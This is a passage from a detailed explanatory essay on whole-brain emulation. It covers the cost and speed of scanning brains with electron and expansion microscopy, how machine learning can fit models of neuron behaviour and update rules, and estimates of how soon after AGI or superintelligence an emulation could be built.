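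Delivering the barcodes to neurons is the bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an advanced virus that reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells from the bloodstream, and a neuron's distant branches may contain a different mix of proteins from its cell body. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcodes can't help with an already preserved brain. Anyone who wanted a personal emulation would need gene therapy throughout the brain before it was preserved. Each round of staining adds another pass under the microscope, so the method saves proofreading partly by adding imaging.

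### How long electron microscopes would take

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan neighbouring patches at once. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a sustained rate of 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes.

A microscope-year is the imaging that one microscope does in a year of continuous running. A mouse brain at 10 nanometres has about 500 million billion voxels. At 200 million voxels a second, imaging it would take 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 microscopes. This figure is a projection, though people sometimes repeat it as if such a scan had taken place. Wellcome's plan of 20 microscopes for about five years is a similar calculation.

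Current projects are slower. The Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. That is at most one cubic millimetre per microscope per year, while the projected rate is more than six. The five years include developing the method, so this understates the imaging speed a little, but no one has yet sustained the projected rate for years.

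A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one worked for five years, a project would need 38,000 of them, which would cost between $38 billion and $760 billion to buy and maintain. Schons estimates that a first human scan would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times his estimate for a mouse. He assumes today's equipment prices and nearly automatic proofreading.

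### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy replaces these instruments with much cheaper ones. A light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, because light waves blur them, so the tissue has to be enlarged first. Technicians form a gel inside the tissue, loosen the tissue's own structure and add water, which swells the gel and pulls everything apart evenly. Repeating this with further gels can enlarge the tissue 16 times or more in each direction. At 16 times, points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart.

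In 2025, researchers using a method called LICONN showed that software can trace neurons densely in tissue imaged with a standard microscope. They imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, and their reconstruction was about as accurate as those from electron microscopy. At that speed, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

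Much faster optics exist. A microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, against LICONN's 17 million, and costs only $175,000 to $250,000. Its developers imaged whole mouse brains, swollen threefold, in 24 hours per colour. If ExA-SPIM could image LICONN's tissue at its full speed, it would be 56 times as fast:

| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain | What researchers have shown |
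|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years | Millimetre-scale samples |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 370 | 900,000 | 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 | Each half separately, never together |

At current prices, 16,000 microscopes, enough to scan a human brain in a year, would cost $2.8–4 billion. Tissue processing, storage and staff would cost extra. The microscopes alone would cost far more than the "under $100 million" that Robert McIntyre suggested in 2023, which would buy at most about 570 of them.

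The 16,000 figure also depends on optics that don't exist yet. ExA-SPIM resolves 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres in tissue swollen fourfold. In LICONN's tissue, swollen sixteenfold, the same lens would resolve about 60 by 60 by 190 nanometres, which is roughly three to four times too coarse in each direction. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a new lens in development should get closer to the resolution needed, reaching 50 nanometres sideways in tissue swollen twelvefold. Swelling also spreads the fluorescent labels through thousands of times the volume, so each voxel is dimmer and may need a longer exposure. LICONN used an ordinary microscope, so its speed doesn't show how fast the method could go, but the 56-fold speedup is a target that hasn't been measured.

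*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares electron and expansion microscopy in more detail. It also concludes that mapping a mouse brain might be possible in the near future and that mapping a human brain is a more distant goal.

### What AI could change about imaging

AI could help most by reducing how much imaging a project needs. Better tracing software might work from coarser images. If voxels were 25 nanometres across instead of 10, a brain would have about a sixteenth as many, and the electron microscope time for a human brain would fall from 190,000 microscope-years to about 12,000. But the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels wide, and connectomics researchers usually ask for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres. LICONN's developers have also trained software to predict the positions of some synaptic proteins from the structural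 image alone. This could reduce the number of staining rounds a scan needs, which also depends on how much molecular detail an emulation requires.

AI could also design better lenses and cameras, spot a bad image while the tissue is still under the microscope, and run the robots that handle samples. A human brain would make 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. If each block took an hour and a half to handle, the work would occupy about 900 people for a year, which is a reasonable job for robots. Nobody builds tens of thousands of research microscopes today, but they are fairly simple machines, and AI that could run factories could presumably make that many. Scanning time falls in proportion to the number of microscopes, so 64,000 would finish in three months what 16,000 do in a year.

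AI would not speed up the chemistry in the same way. Preservatives and stains have to diffuse into tissue, and gels have to set and swell. One widely used protocol takes four to five days for sections only 50 to 70 microns thick, and preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks. Extra workers, machines or computers cannot shorten this serial time, because each step must wait for the one before. AI might find a faster protocol, but somebody would have to test it on tissue, and each test would also take days.

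Weeks are still very short compared with the decades in most emulation forecasts. Getting the process to work reliably on a whole brain is more likely to be the slow part. Large pieces of tissue tend to swell unevenly, and cutting smooth slices about a millimetre thick gets harder as brains get bigger. A mistake can also ruin the only copy. Schons adds that much of the skill comes from years at the bench and that any of the dozens of steps in the process can fail. That is a strong reason to expect only modest help from today's AI, which mostly works through a screen. It applies less to AGI with capable robots, which could practise on thousands of animal samples at once, although each round of practice would still take as long as the chemistry.

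### Could a different kind of scan be much faster?

All these totals are for imaging the whole brain voxel by voxel with a microscope. A very capable AI might find a better method, and several candidates exist.

X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so using them would avoid much of the cutting. Researchers have used them to see individual synapses in small samples, at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres. The main difficulty is that X-rays damage the tissue, and seeing smaller details takes a higher dose. The X-rays also usually have to come from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users.

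The SYNAPSE collaboration, which coordinates about ten synchrotrons, plans to map a whole human brain with X-rays, but only at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. Its next goal is to scan 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, which would cover a human brain in about 70 days. At the same number of voxels per second, a scan at 20 nanometres would take over 600 years. One proposal is to swell the tissue before X-raying it, which would solve the resolution problem but leave just as many voxels to record.

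Another approach is to map the brain with DNA sequencing. Viruses give each neuron a unique genetic barcode, and sequencing machines read which barcodes turn up where. These methods can trace where more than 100,000 neurons send their axons in a single experiment, but they have mapped detailed connections for only hundreds, because it is hard to get barcodes to synapses and read them there. Like E11 Bio's proteins, these methods require infecting a living brain.

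Scanning a living brain from outside looks even less promising. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and MRI is thousands of times too coarse to show synapses. These limits come from physics, so better software can do little to remove them.

The most radical idea is to send molecular machines, devices smaller than a cell, into the tissue to record it from within. Billions of them could work at once. With one device per neuron, each would cover a cube about 24 microns on a side and would need to record only about 5,000 voxels a second to finish in a month.

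Whether the devices could get their data out, a common objection, depends on where the data is processed. Sending out every voxel would be hopeless, but a finished wiring diagram is far smaller, perhaps 2 petabytes at 100 bits per synapse, and could be sent out over a month at less than a gigabyte a second in total. To produce it, each device would need to recognise synapses by itself, track its position and draw power without overheating the tissue. No one has built anything close to this, so there is no basis for estimating when it might work, with or without AI.

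Expansion microscopy is a reason not to dismiss such ideas entirely. Light microscopes seemed too blurry for this kind of mapping until researchers showed in 2015 that they could enlarge the specimen. Enlarging a specimen is much simpler than building a molecular machine, yet it still took ten years to get from that demonstration to LICONN's map of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

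## Learning how neurons behave and change

A perfect wiring map would not run by itself. To turn it into a working model, someone has to specify what each neuron does with the signals that reach it. In one of the simplest useful models, the voltage V of neuron i changes like this:

τᵢ × dVᵢ/dt = (Eᵢ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × f(Vⱼ)

Without input, a neuron's voltage drifts back to a resting level E at a rate set by the time constant τ. Each neuron j that connects to this neuron pushes its voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection, w, and on how much signal neuron j releases at its own voltage, f(Vⱼ). The synapse counts in a wiring map are a rough guide to w, but the map doesn't contain τ, E or f.

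The update rules add a second equation for each w, describing how w grows or shrinks with activity and the surrounding chemistry. Neuroscientists know much less about this equation than about the first.

### Fast signalling and slow change

Electrical signals pass through a neuron in milliseconds, and physiologists have tested the equations that describe them over decades. How much detail a model should include is still an open question. A model that divides each neuron's branches into compartments takes about 100 times as much computing as one that treats the neuron as a single point. Schons says that even a digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that detailed ones often have millions.

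Slower processes involve more of the cell's chemistry, and researchers understand them less well:

| What changes | Over what time | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's voltage | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations |
| Synapses that briefly strengthen or tire with use | Tenths of a second to seconds | Standard models exist |
| Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Minutes to hours | Models reproduce laboratory protocols, but may fail for natural activity |
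| Synapses that form and disappear | Days to weeks | Poor |

Measurement is the main difficulty. To learn how a synapse changes over a week, researchers would like to see its molecules at the start and again at the end. The methods that show this much detail only work on preserved tissue, so researchers can observe each synapse only once.

Learning also seems to be sensitive to small chemical changes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep. By contrast, some people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. This suggests that fast signalling tolerates errors better than the update rules do, although the comparison is loose because benzodiazepines act on fast signalling too. If fast signalling is more tolerant, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might talk sensibly at first and then become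 less like the original person, much as someone's character can change on a long course of medication.

### What machine learning can already predict

So far, machine learning has helped mostly with fast signalling. Modellers can now set unknown parameters the way engineers train an AI network. They run the model, calculate how its error would change if they adjusted each parameter slightly, adjust them all at once to reduce the error, and repeat. *Jaxley* describes a simulator that does this for biologically detailed neurons, and reports training about 106,000 parameters, including those for the ion channels in every branch of 64 realistic cells, until the network could recognise handwritten digits. Because the network was trained on an image task rather than on recordings from a brain, the result shows that computers can tune this many biological parameters, but not that they would find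 the true values.

The fly's visual system provides a better test. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections with essentially the equation above. They assumed that neurons of the same type share τ and E, and that a connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant for that pair of cell types. With 64 cell types, this left 734 unknown numbers to estimate, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

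They set those numbers without recordings of neural activity, by training the model to detect motion in video clips, which is what biologists think this part of the fly's brain does. A small second network computed the answer from the activity of the model's neurons, but it used only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The team then compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

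Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to dimming. The median prediction across many trained copies of the model was right for all 32, and the copy that did best on the motion task was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, cell types T4 and T5.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested what the wiring and the training each contributed. A model with the full connectome but random parameters still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well, but did poorly on the direction of motion. A trained model with only the average wiring between cell types predicted poorly. These comparisons address the kind of doubt that Srinivas Turaga, a member of the team, later raised about whether Eon's virtual fly needed its connectome to walk.

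The method may be hard to apply elsewhere in the brain. The model treats the fly's visual system as one small circuit repeated 721 times, which is why so few parameters were enough. Biologists also knew what task the circuit performed. The parts of a human brain that hold someone's memories of school do not consist of identical copies, and nobody could write down their task.

The wiring of mouse cortex is less regular. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons from electron microscope data, measurements of individual synapses and large-scale electrode recordings. They trained it on brief responses to moving stripes, and it then generalised to natural scenes. Training took about 6.5 hours on one GPU, so fitting a model of this size takes little computing.

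Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a network that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex without using the neurons' wiring. Its inputs are the video the mouse is watching and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. They trained the network's central part on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept that part fixed and fitted only the rest.

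Each prediction's score was its correlation with the real response, adjusted so that 1 is the best any model could do given the noise. To get a median score above 0.65 in every new mouse, models trained from scratch needed over an hour of recordings, while those that reused the central part needed less than half an hour. The models that reused the central part also better predicted responses to moving dots and other stimuli that were not in their training data.

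This matters for emulation because recording time is scarce. If most of what a model needs is common to all mice, or all people, an individual would have to supply only the rest. The method has already helped researchers model the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that they both recorded and mapped. They could record for only about 42 minutes per session before slicing the mouse's brain, but the shared core raised the median scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can now show the model new videos and estimate how the lost neurons would have responded.

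The model is still a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because nothing inside it corresponds to the mouse's circuits. Its score of 0.65 also means it captures only about 40 percent of the variation that a perfect model could predict. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to more data, so better AI alone might not close the gap.

Predicting a whole brain's activity from its past activity is harder. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this, based on a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish. The fish swam against moving patterns in virtual reality with its head fixed in place. A model receives either a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and has to forecast the next half minute for every neuron.

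Most of the models tested beat simple guesses, such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but left plenty of room for improvement. Models that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best. Models that worked on separate activity traces seemed to make little use of what other neurons were doing, which is worrying if the aim is to learn how neurons affect each other. The recording is also coarse. It has one frame every 0.9 seconds, while a spike lasts about a millisecond, and it tracks firing indirectly, through calcium that rises when a neuron fires.

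Other groups have since worked on the same problem. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 when forecasting each neuron's probability of firing one time step (about a third of a second) ahead. If most neurons are silent most of the time, a model that always guessed close to zero would also have a small average error, though this model does follow individual bursts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI system that wrote forecasting programs for ZAPBench. One program was designed to infer from the neurons' activity how they influence each other, as a substitute for the missing connectome. It matched the trace-based models but did not beat the best video model.

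Researchers imaged that fish's brain with an electron microscope after the recording, and proofreaders are now working on its real connectome. The finished map should let researchers test whether the wiring improves forecasts for a whole vertebrate brain as much as it did for the fly's visual system.

### Many settings fit the same recordings

A model can match every recording and still have the wrong parameters. A weak synapse onto an excitable neuron can produce the same response as a strong synapse onto a less excitable one, and the difference may show up only when the synapse or the neuron changes. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that more than one set of values fits the data.

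Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the fly model on the same connectome and task. The copies performed similarly but ended up with different parameter values. They shared broad features such as a preference for brightening, which may be enough for studying vision. An emulation would need finer agreement, because small errors could build up as it runs.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used two artificial networks to work out how many recordings would solve the problem. The "teacher" stands for a real brain, and the "student" has the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the others.

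When the student knew the wiring, it could predict the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones. Without the wiring, it failed. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe the activity, so a thousand neurons that always rise and fall together have a dimensionality of one. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the circuit for an adult's sense of direction. The fuller account, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, adds that a connectome without recordings is often not enough to predict activity, and that the theory can identify which neurons are most worth recording.

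This is encouraging because current methods are far from being able to record everything. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second. The best optical methods now record a million cells 20 times a second, which produces 20 million data points a second, nearly a million times fewer.

How useful a partial recording would be depends on the dimensionality of real brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates it at about 30 for the worm, hundreds for the zebrafish, and between 10,000 and a million for the mouse. Together, the two works suggest that a mouse's connectome plus recordings from a modest fraction of its 70 million neurons might be enough, though neither draws this conclusion. Microscopes can already record about a million neurons in mouse cortex.

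The mouse figure is an uncertain extrapolation that spans a factor of 100. Animals in these experiments do only a few things, and brain activity probably has more dimensions over a whole life than in an hour of watching videos. Optical methods reach only the outer millimetre or so of the brain, while the most useful neurons to record may lie deeper. The student networks also started with exact wiring, whereas a real map has tracing errors and gives only a rough idea of synaptic strength. Recordings for a personal emulation would also require electrodes or genetically modified neurons in a living person.

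Zanichelli and colleagues think that passive recording will often not be enough, and that researchers will have to intervene on some neurons, for example with optogenetics, and watch how the others respond. Some neuroscientists have proposed doing this systematically for every neuron in the worm. AI could make such experiments more efficient. If 50 models fit the existing data equally well, a program can search for the intervention for which their predictions differ most, and one experiment can then rule out many of them.

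All of this concerns the first equation. In the teacher and student networks, the connections stay fixed, and a recording of an hour or two captures little of the changes that take days. Two models could predict exactly the same spikes over an afternoon and still have completely different update rules. Scanning people's brains over months would not help much either, because each point in a scan averages over thousands or even millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

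### Two ways to find the update rules

AI would need examples to learn how neurons behave and change. Each example would record a neuron's type, its starting state, the signals it received and its state some time later. Researchers could produce these examples with living neurons or molecular simulations. The costs below are rough estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

In the experimental version, a laboratory grows human neurons from stem cells on plates with 384 small wells. Technicians or robots stimulate the neurons with light or electricity, preserve them after a set time and measure their molecules under a microscope. At scale, each measurement might cost $30–100, mostly for materials and microscope time. One automated culture system, costing $1–5 million, could handle about 38,000 wells at a time and supply about a dozen microscopes.

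| Measurements | Microscopes | Culture systems | Cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | About $100 million |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn how neurons behave and change. A million would cost far less than the $2.8–4 billion of microscopes needed for a one-year human scan, but 100 million would cost more. Physiologists used a few hundred recordings to work out the classic timing rule for one type of synapse, in which the order of two spikes determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. Models of single chemical pathways have used thousands of measurements. No one seems to have tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

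The number of measurements needed depends largely on how far researchers can study each type of neuron separately. The human brain has perhaps 100 to 1,000 distinct types. With 1,000 types, a million measurements would allow 1,000 for each. But if the rules for how neurons behave and change depend on which two types meet at a synapse, there are up to a million combinations, and even 100 measurements for each would come to 100 million. Accounting for the effects of hormones, drugs and sleep could multiply the total again.

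A dish of cultured neurons is also a poor copy of a brain. It has no body, sleep or natural activity, so rules learned from it might not hold in a person's brain. Researchers would have to check those rules in living animals.

The alternative is to simulate the molecules in a synapse and calculate how the synapse changes. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues published a simulation of about 1,000 molecules of one signalling system in a single dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about ten days on one supercomputer node.

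A useful simulation would have to cover minutes to hours and include 10 to 100 times as much chemistry. On GPUs, that might cost $20,000 to $2 million per run, assuming someone first rewrites the software for them. Each run would reveal more than an experiment, because the program can record the state of every molecule at every moment, while an experiment destroys the neuron to measure it once. If one run were worth 10 to 100 experiments, replacing a million experiments would take 10,000 to 100,000 runs and cost $200 million to $200 billion, compared with about $100 million to do the experiments in the lab.

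Simulating a synapse would also be slow. At the speed of the 2025 simulation, one hour of its activity would take ten years to compute. Extra computers could simulate other synapses in parallel, but could not easily speed up any single one, because each moment depends on the one before.

Simulation therefore needs much better algorithms to be useful, and AI might provide them. Present methods track individual molecules in steps of about a microsecond. If a synapse's future depends on only a few totals, such as how much of a certain enzyme is active, a program could skip most of those steps. Such large savings are common in physics, but nobody knows whether synapses allow them. Someone would still have to measure how fast the molecules react and check the simulation's results against real neurons.

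AI has fewer ways to make experiments cheaper. It could choose more informative ones, and might find ways to get many measurements from a single well. It couldn't do much to speed up the growth of neurons, which need one to three months before their synapses work and can change with use.

A laboratory can avoid repeating this delay by starting a new batch of neurons every week. After the first few months, it will have mature neurons every week, so researchers can try a new pattern of stimulation without waiting. They have to wait again only when they need different neurons, such as ones with an altered gene. The slow update rules impose a stricter limit, because a steady supply of neurons doesn't shorten an experiment that tracks how a synapse changes over three weeks.

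The field would have to do most of this work only once, because people seem to differ more in their wiring than in their update rules. Genetic differences do affect the proteins involved, so the rules may need adapting to each person. With a good molecular simulation, that could mean little more than entering the person's versions of the proteins, while experiments might require growing neurons with the relevant genes.

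### AI at the laboratory bench

Growing and measuring a million wells of neurons is lab work, and there is much less evidence that AI helps with lab work than with software. An AI that writes forecasting programs can test each one against ZAPBench and immediately try another. A lab experiment can fail because of a contaminated dish or an unsteady hand, and it may take weeks to find out.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent (about 4 of 77) completed the core task, compared with 6.6 percent (about 5 of 76) of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate. Still, the results make it unlikely that those models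 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the laboratories that would work on emulation. A beginner's main problem may be handling the materials, which a chatbot can't do for them. Experts already have that skill, and might gain more from help with choosing experiments, spotting faults in the data or finding out why a protocol failed. They could also recognize the AI's bad suggestions. A trial of novices can't measure these benefits. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

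Robotic laboratories differ even more from the trial, because the AI's instructions go to a machine that performs each step the same way every time. Robots already do much of the repetitive work of feeding cells and moving liquids. An AI in charge of such a laboratory could design an experiment, run it, read the results and plan the next one without waiting for anybody. If each experiment took an hour, it could do many rounds a day. Results from neurons might take weeks, so it would have to run thousands of different experiments at once and learn as much as possible from each round.

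## How long after AGI emulation could arrive

Neurons take weeks or months to grow and change, so emulation could not follow AGI within days, however intelligent the AI was. Estimates of the delay range from under a year to several decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how much waiting AI could remove from the research, and partly because they measure the delay between different events.

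### Where the clock starts and stops

Some forecasters count the time to emulation from AGI and others from superintelligence. AGI would in effect give neuroscience many more competent scientists, while a superintelligence might also find methods that no human scientist would think of. Estimates that start from superintelligence leave out the time between the two, and nobody knows how long that will be. It could be a few months if AI takes over its own development, or years if each advance needs many more chips and power stations.

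The first generic human emulation would probably come well before the first emulation of a specific person, which needs a complete map of that person's wiring as well as working update rules.

According to the Foresight Institute, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed at the 2023 workshop that researchers build a standard "blueprint" brain and fine-tune it with an individual's data, such as EEG recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. This shortcut could bring the two dates closer together. But an EEG adds up the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it couldn't supply a missing childhood memory.

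Other forecasters are predicting a later event, the transformation of the economy by emulations. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulations, told the same workshop that such an age could begin in the next century, with a transition of less than ten years. That transition doesn't include the time neuroscientists would need to make the first emulation.

An invented history shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, superintelligence in 2034, a generic human emulation in 2037 and a personal one in 2041:

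| | To a generic emulation | To a personal emulation |
|---|---|---|
| From AGI | 5 years | 9 years |
| From superintelligence | 3 years | 7 years |

Four forecasters could agree on all these dates and still say that emulation takes three, five, seven or nine years, because they use different definitions. They might then argue about brain chemistry instead of comparing those definitions.

### The limit on any speed-up

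With the same start and end points, the delay depends on how the remaining work divides into thinking and waiting. Computer scientists have a rule for this, called Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Applied to research, it becomes:

time left = thinking time ÷ speed-up + serial time

Thinking here includes everything AI can do on a computer, such as designing experiments, writing software and interpreting results. Suppose emulation would take human scientists another 30 years, of which 24 are thinking and 6 are waiting for tissue, chemistry and animals. If none of the waiting can be shortened, the totals are:

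| Speed-up of thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| 2 times | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 100 times | 0.24 | 6 | 6.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first tenfold speed-up in thinking saves more than 21 years, the next saves about two, and all further speed-ups combined save less than three months. Infinitely fast thinking would make the whole project only five times as fast. Once AI thinks ten times as fast as people, further speed-ups matter less than finding out how much of the six years is really serial.

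Some of the waiting in research is probably avoidable. Scientists queue for microscopes, grants and deliveries, and more equipment and money would remove those queues. They also try things one after another because they lack the resources to try them together. Suppose there are 64 equally likely rules for how a certain synapse changes, and each experiment takes a month. Testing the rules one at a time could take 63 months. Experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining rules would take six. Testing all 64 at once would take one month, provided that the true rule was on the list.

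If it was not, somebody would have to study the results, think of new rules and start another round. Experiments are serial when the next one depends on a result that nobody could have predicted. In the 30-year example, if parallel work and better-chosen experiments cut the waiting from six years to two, a tenfold speed-up in thinking would leave 4.4 years instead of 8.4. If thinking took no time at all, two years would remain.

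Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, makes a similar argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He says experiments and hardware designs need some minimum number of repetitions, because logic alone can't provide the same information. But he thinks many of biology's big discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

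His evidence that thinking has been the scarcer resource is that scientists often could have made discoveries much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a good example but a favourable one, because CRISPR was already there to be noticed, while emulation also requires a great deal of measurement that no insight can replace.

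### A schedule for the fastest case

To find the shortest plausible delay, suppose that superintelligent AI, capable robots and about $10 billion for equipment are all ready on the first day. AI then does the tracing, proofreading and experimental design in almost no time. The physical work remains, and a rough schedule for it has three stages:

| Stage | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
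| Neuron behaviour | Growing neurons, working out the update rules and checking them on fresh neurons | 3–12 |
| Mouse validation | Scanning a mouse brain, running the emulation, comparing it with the animal's behaviour and correcting mistakes | 2–4 |
| Human scan | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing the brain | 2–4 |
| Total | | 7–20 |

The stages have to run largely in this order because a mouse emulation is a poor test without update rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on mice. Finishing in six months would require some overlap, such as scanning the first mouse while the neurons are still growing, and every stage would have to succeed on the first attempt. The three stages alone do not add up to several years, so an estimate that long has to include something else.

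For neuron behaviour, the low figure assumes that molecular simulations replace most experiments, so researchers can get the data for the rules from one batch of neurons and confirm them with a second. The high figure assumes that simulations help less and that researchers need three or four batches in a row. The high figure may be too pessimistic, since staggering the batches would avoid most of the repeated waiting.

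Even twelve months looks optimistic in another way, because researchers can't observe a ten-year change in a one-year programme. AI would have to infer the rules behind slow changes from the molecules involved, or by comparing the brains of people and animals of different ages. This would be easy if slow changes are just fast ones accumulating, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

Imaging the mouse brain would be the quick part of the second stage. If expansion microscopy reaches the speed its developers are aiming for, 100 microscopes could do it in less than a month. Checking the emulation's accuracy would take longer. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze before scanning it, test whether the emulation remembers the maze, and then compare how quickly the emulation and living mice learn a new one.

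Present projects move much more slowly. Schons describes a US National Institutes of Health programme, launched in 2023, that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. He thinks recent methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. More microscopes and better software could shorten most of that work, so a scan within weeks is conceivable, but it would be a very large jump.

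### What the schedule leaves out

A human brain scan of two to four months would leave at most three months for imaging, because preparing the tissue takes several weeks. Imaging the brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. The world now makes perhaps a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Raising output from 500 a year to 64,000 would take seven doublings, or three and a half years if output doubled every six months.

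However, manufacturers could draw on more than the microscope industry. The main components are cameras, lasers and precise moving stages, and factories already make cameras and lasers in large numbers for other uses. In mass production, the parts for one microscope might cost $50,000–100,000, or $3–6 billion for 64,000 microscopes. A government or large company that wanted the scan could therefore probably afford them, but the supply of specialised parts may be an obstacle.

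Factories could start work during the first two stages only if engineers already knew what to build. The research on neurons may show that an emulation needs more molecular detail than they planned for, and Schons warns that it may need hundreds of molecular labels. Current methods label about four to six proteins per imaging pass and reach about 20 by staining repeatedly. At five per pass, 200 proteins would take 40 passes, which would turn three months of imaging into ten years unless the project had 40 times as many microscopes. AI might predict many of the proteins from a few others, or from a neuron's shape, but researchers would have to show that this works before they chose the equipment.

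The schedule also allows for only one or two rounds of correction on mice. According to Schons, the larval zebrafish project behind ZAPBench took hundreds of attempts to record and scan one fish, and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. AI would avoid some failed attempts and run others in parallel. But if a mouse emulation failed for a reason nobody understood, each new attempt would add weeks or months.

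Many researchers would also want to test the method on monkeys, because tests on mice can't show whether an emulation preserves the abilities that distinguish primates. If a monkey stage took two to four months, like the mouse stage, the total would rise to 9–24 months.

Then someone has to permit the human scan. Amodei cites the COVID vaccines as an example of fast approval. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in about two. But vaccines were a familiar kind of product, and the approval took place during an emergency. A regulator asked to approve a procedure that destroys a living person's brain would have no close precedent. A project could avoid the hardest version of the question by using the preserved brain of someone who agreed to donate it before dying. This would be enough for a generic emulation, but for a personal one researchers would also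 want recordings and tests made while that person was alive.

Checking a personal emulation could take longest, because slightly wrong update rules might show up only as a slow drift in character. The original person would no longer be available to compare. Friends could say whether the emulation seemed right, but people change anyway, and nobody knows how that person would have changed. Running the emulation faster than a biological brain would help. At five times normal speed, researchers could observe five years of its life in one year. They could also look for drift in emulated mice, since a mouse lives only two or three years.

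These additions stretch the schedule to years. Suppose factories need six months that don't overlap with anything else, monkeys take three months and approval takes nine. That adds 18 months, so the first human emulation would run after about two to three years instead of 7–20 months. If researchers then observed it for three years before accepting it as a particular person, the total would be five to six years. These times are counted from superintelligence, so any gap between AGI and superintelligence must be added to them.

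### Why it could take longer

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps that depend on each other. The arithmetic supports him, because speed-ups multiply only when they apply to the same step. Suppose a project has ten steps that take one year each. If AI makes five of them 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over five years, about half the original time. If AI speeds up nine of them that much, the remaining step still takes a year, and the whole project is about nine times as fast.

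Reliability, by contrast, does multiply across steps. If a procedure has 30 steps and each works 95 percent of the time, only about one run in five succeeds. At 99 percent per step, about three in four do. A robot that handled tissue more consistently than a technician could therefore save far more time than its working speed alone would suggest. Schons's point about speed is sound, but because the process can fail in many ways, AI also has many chances to reduce repeated work.

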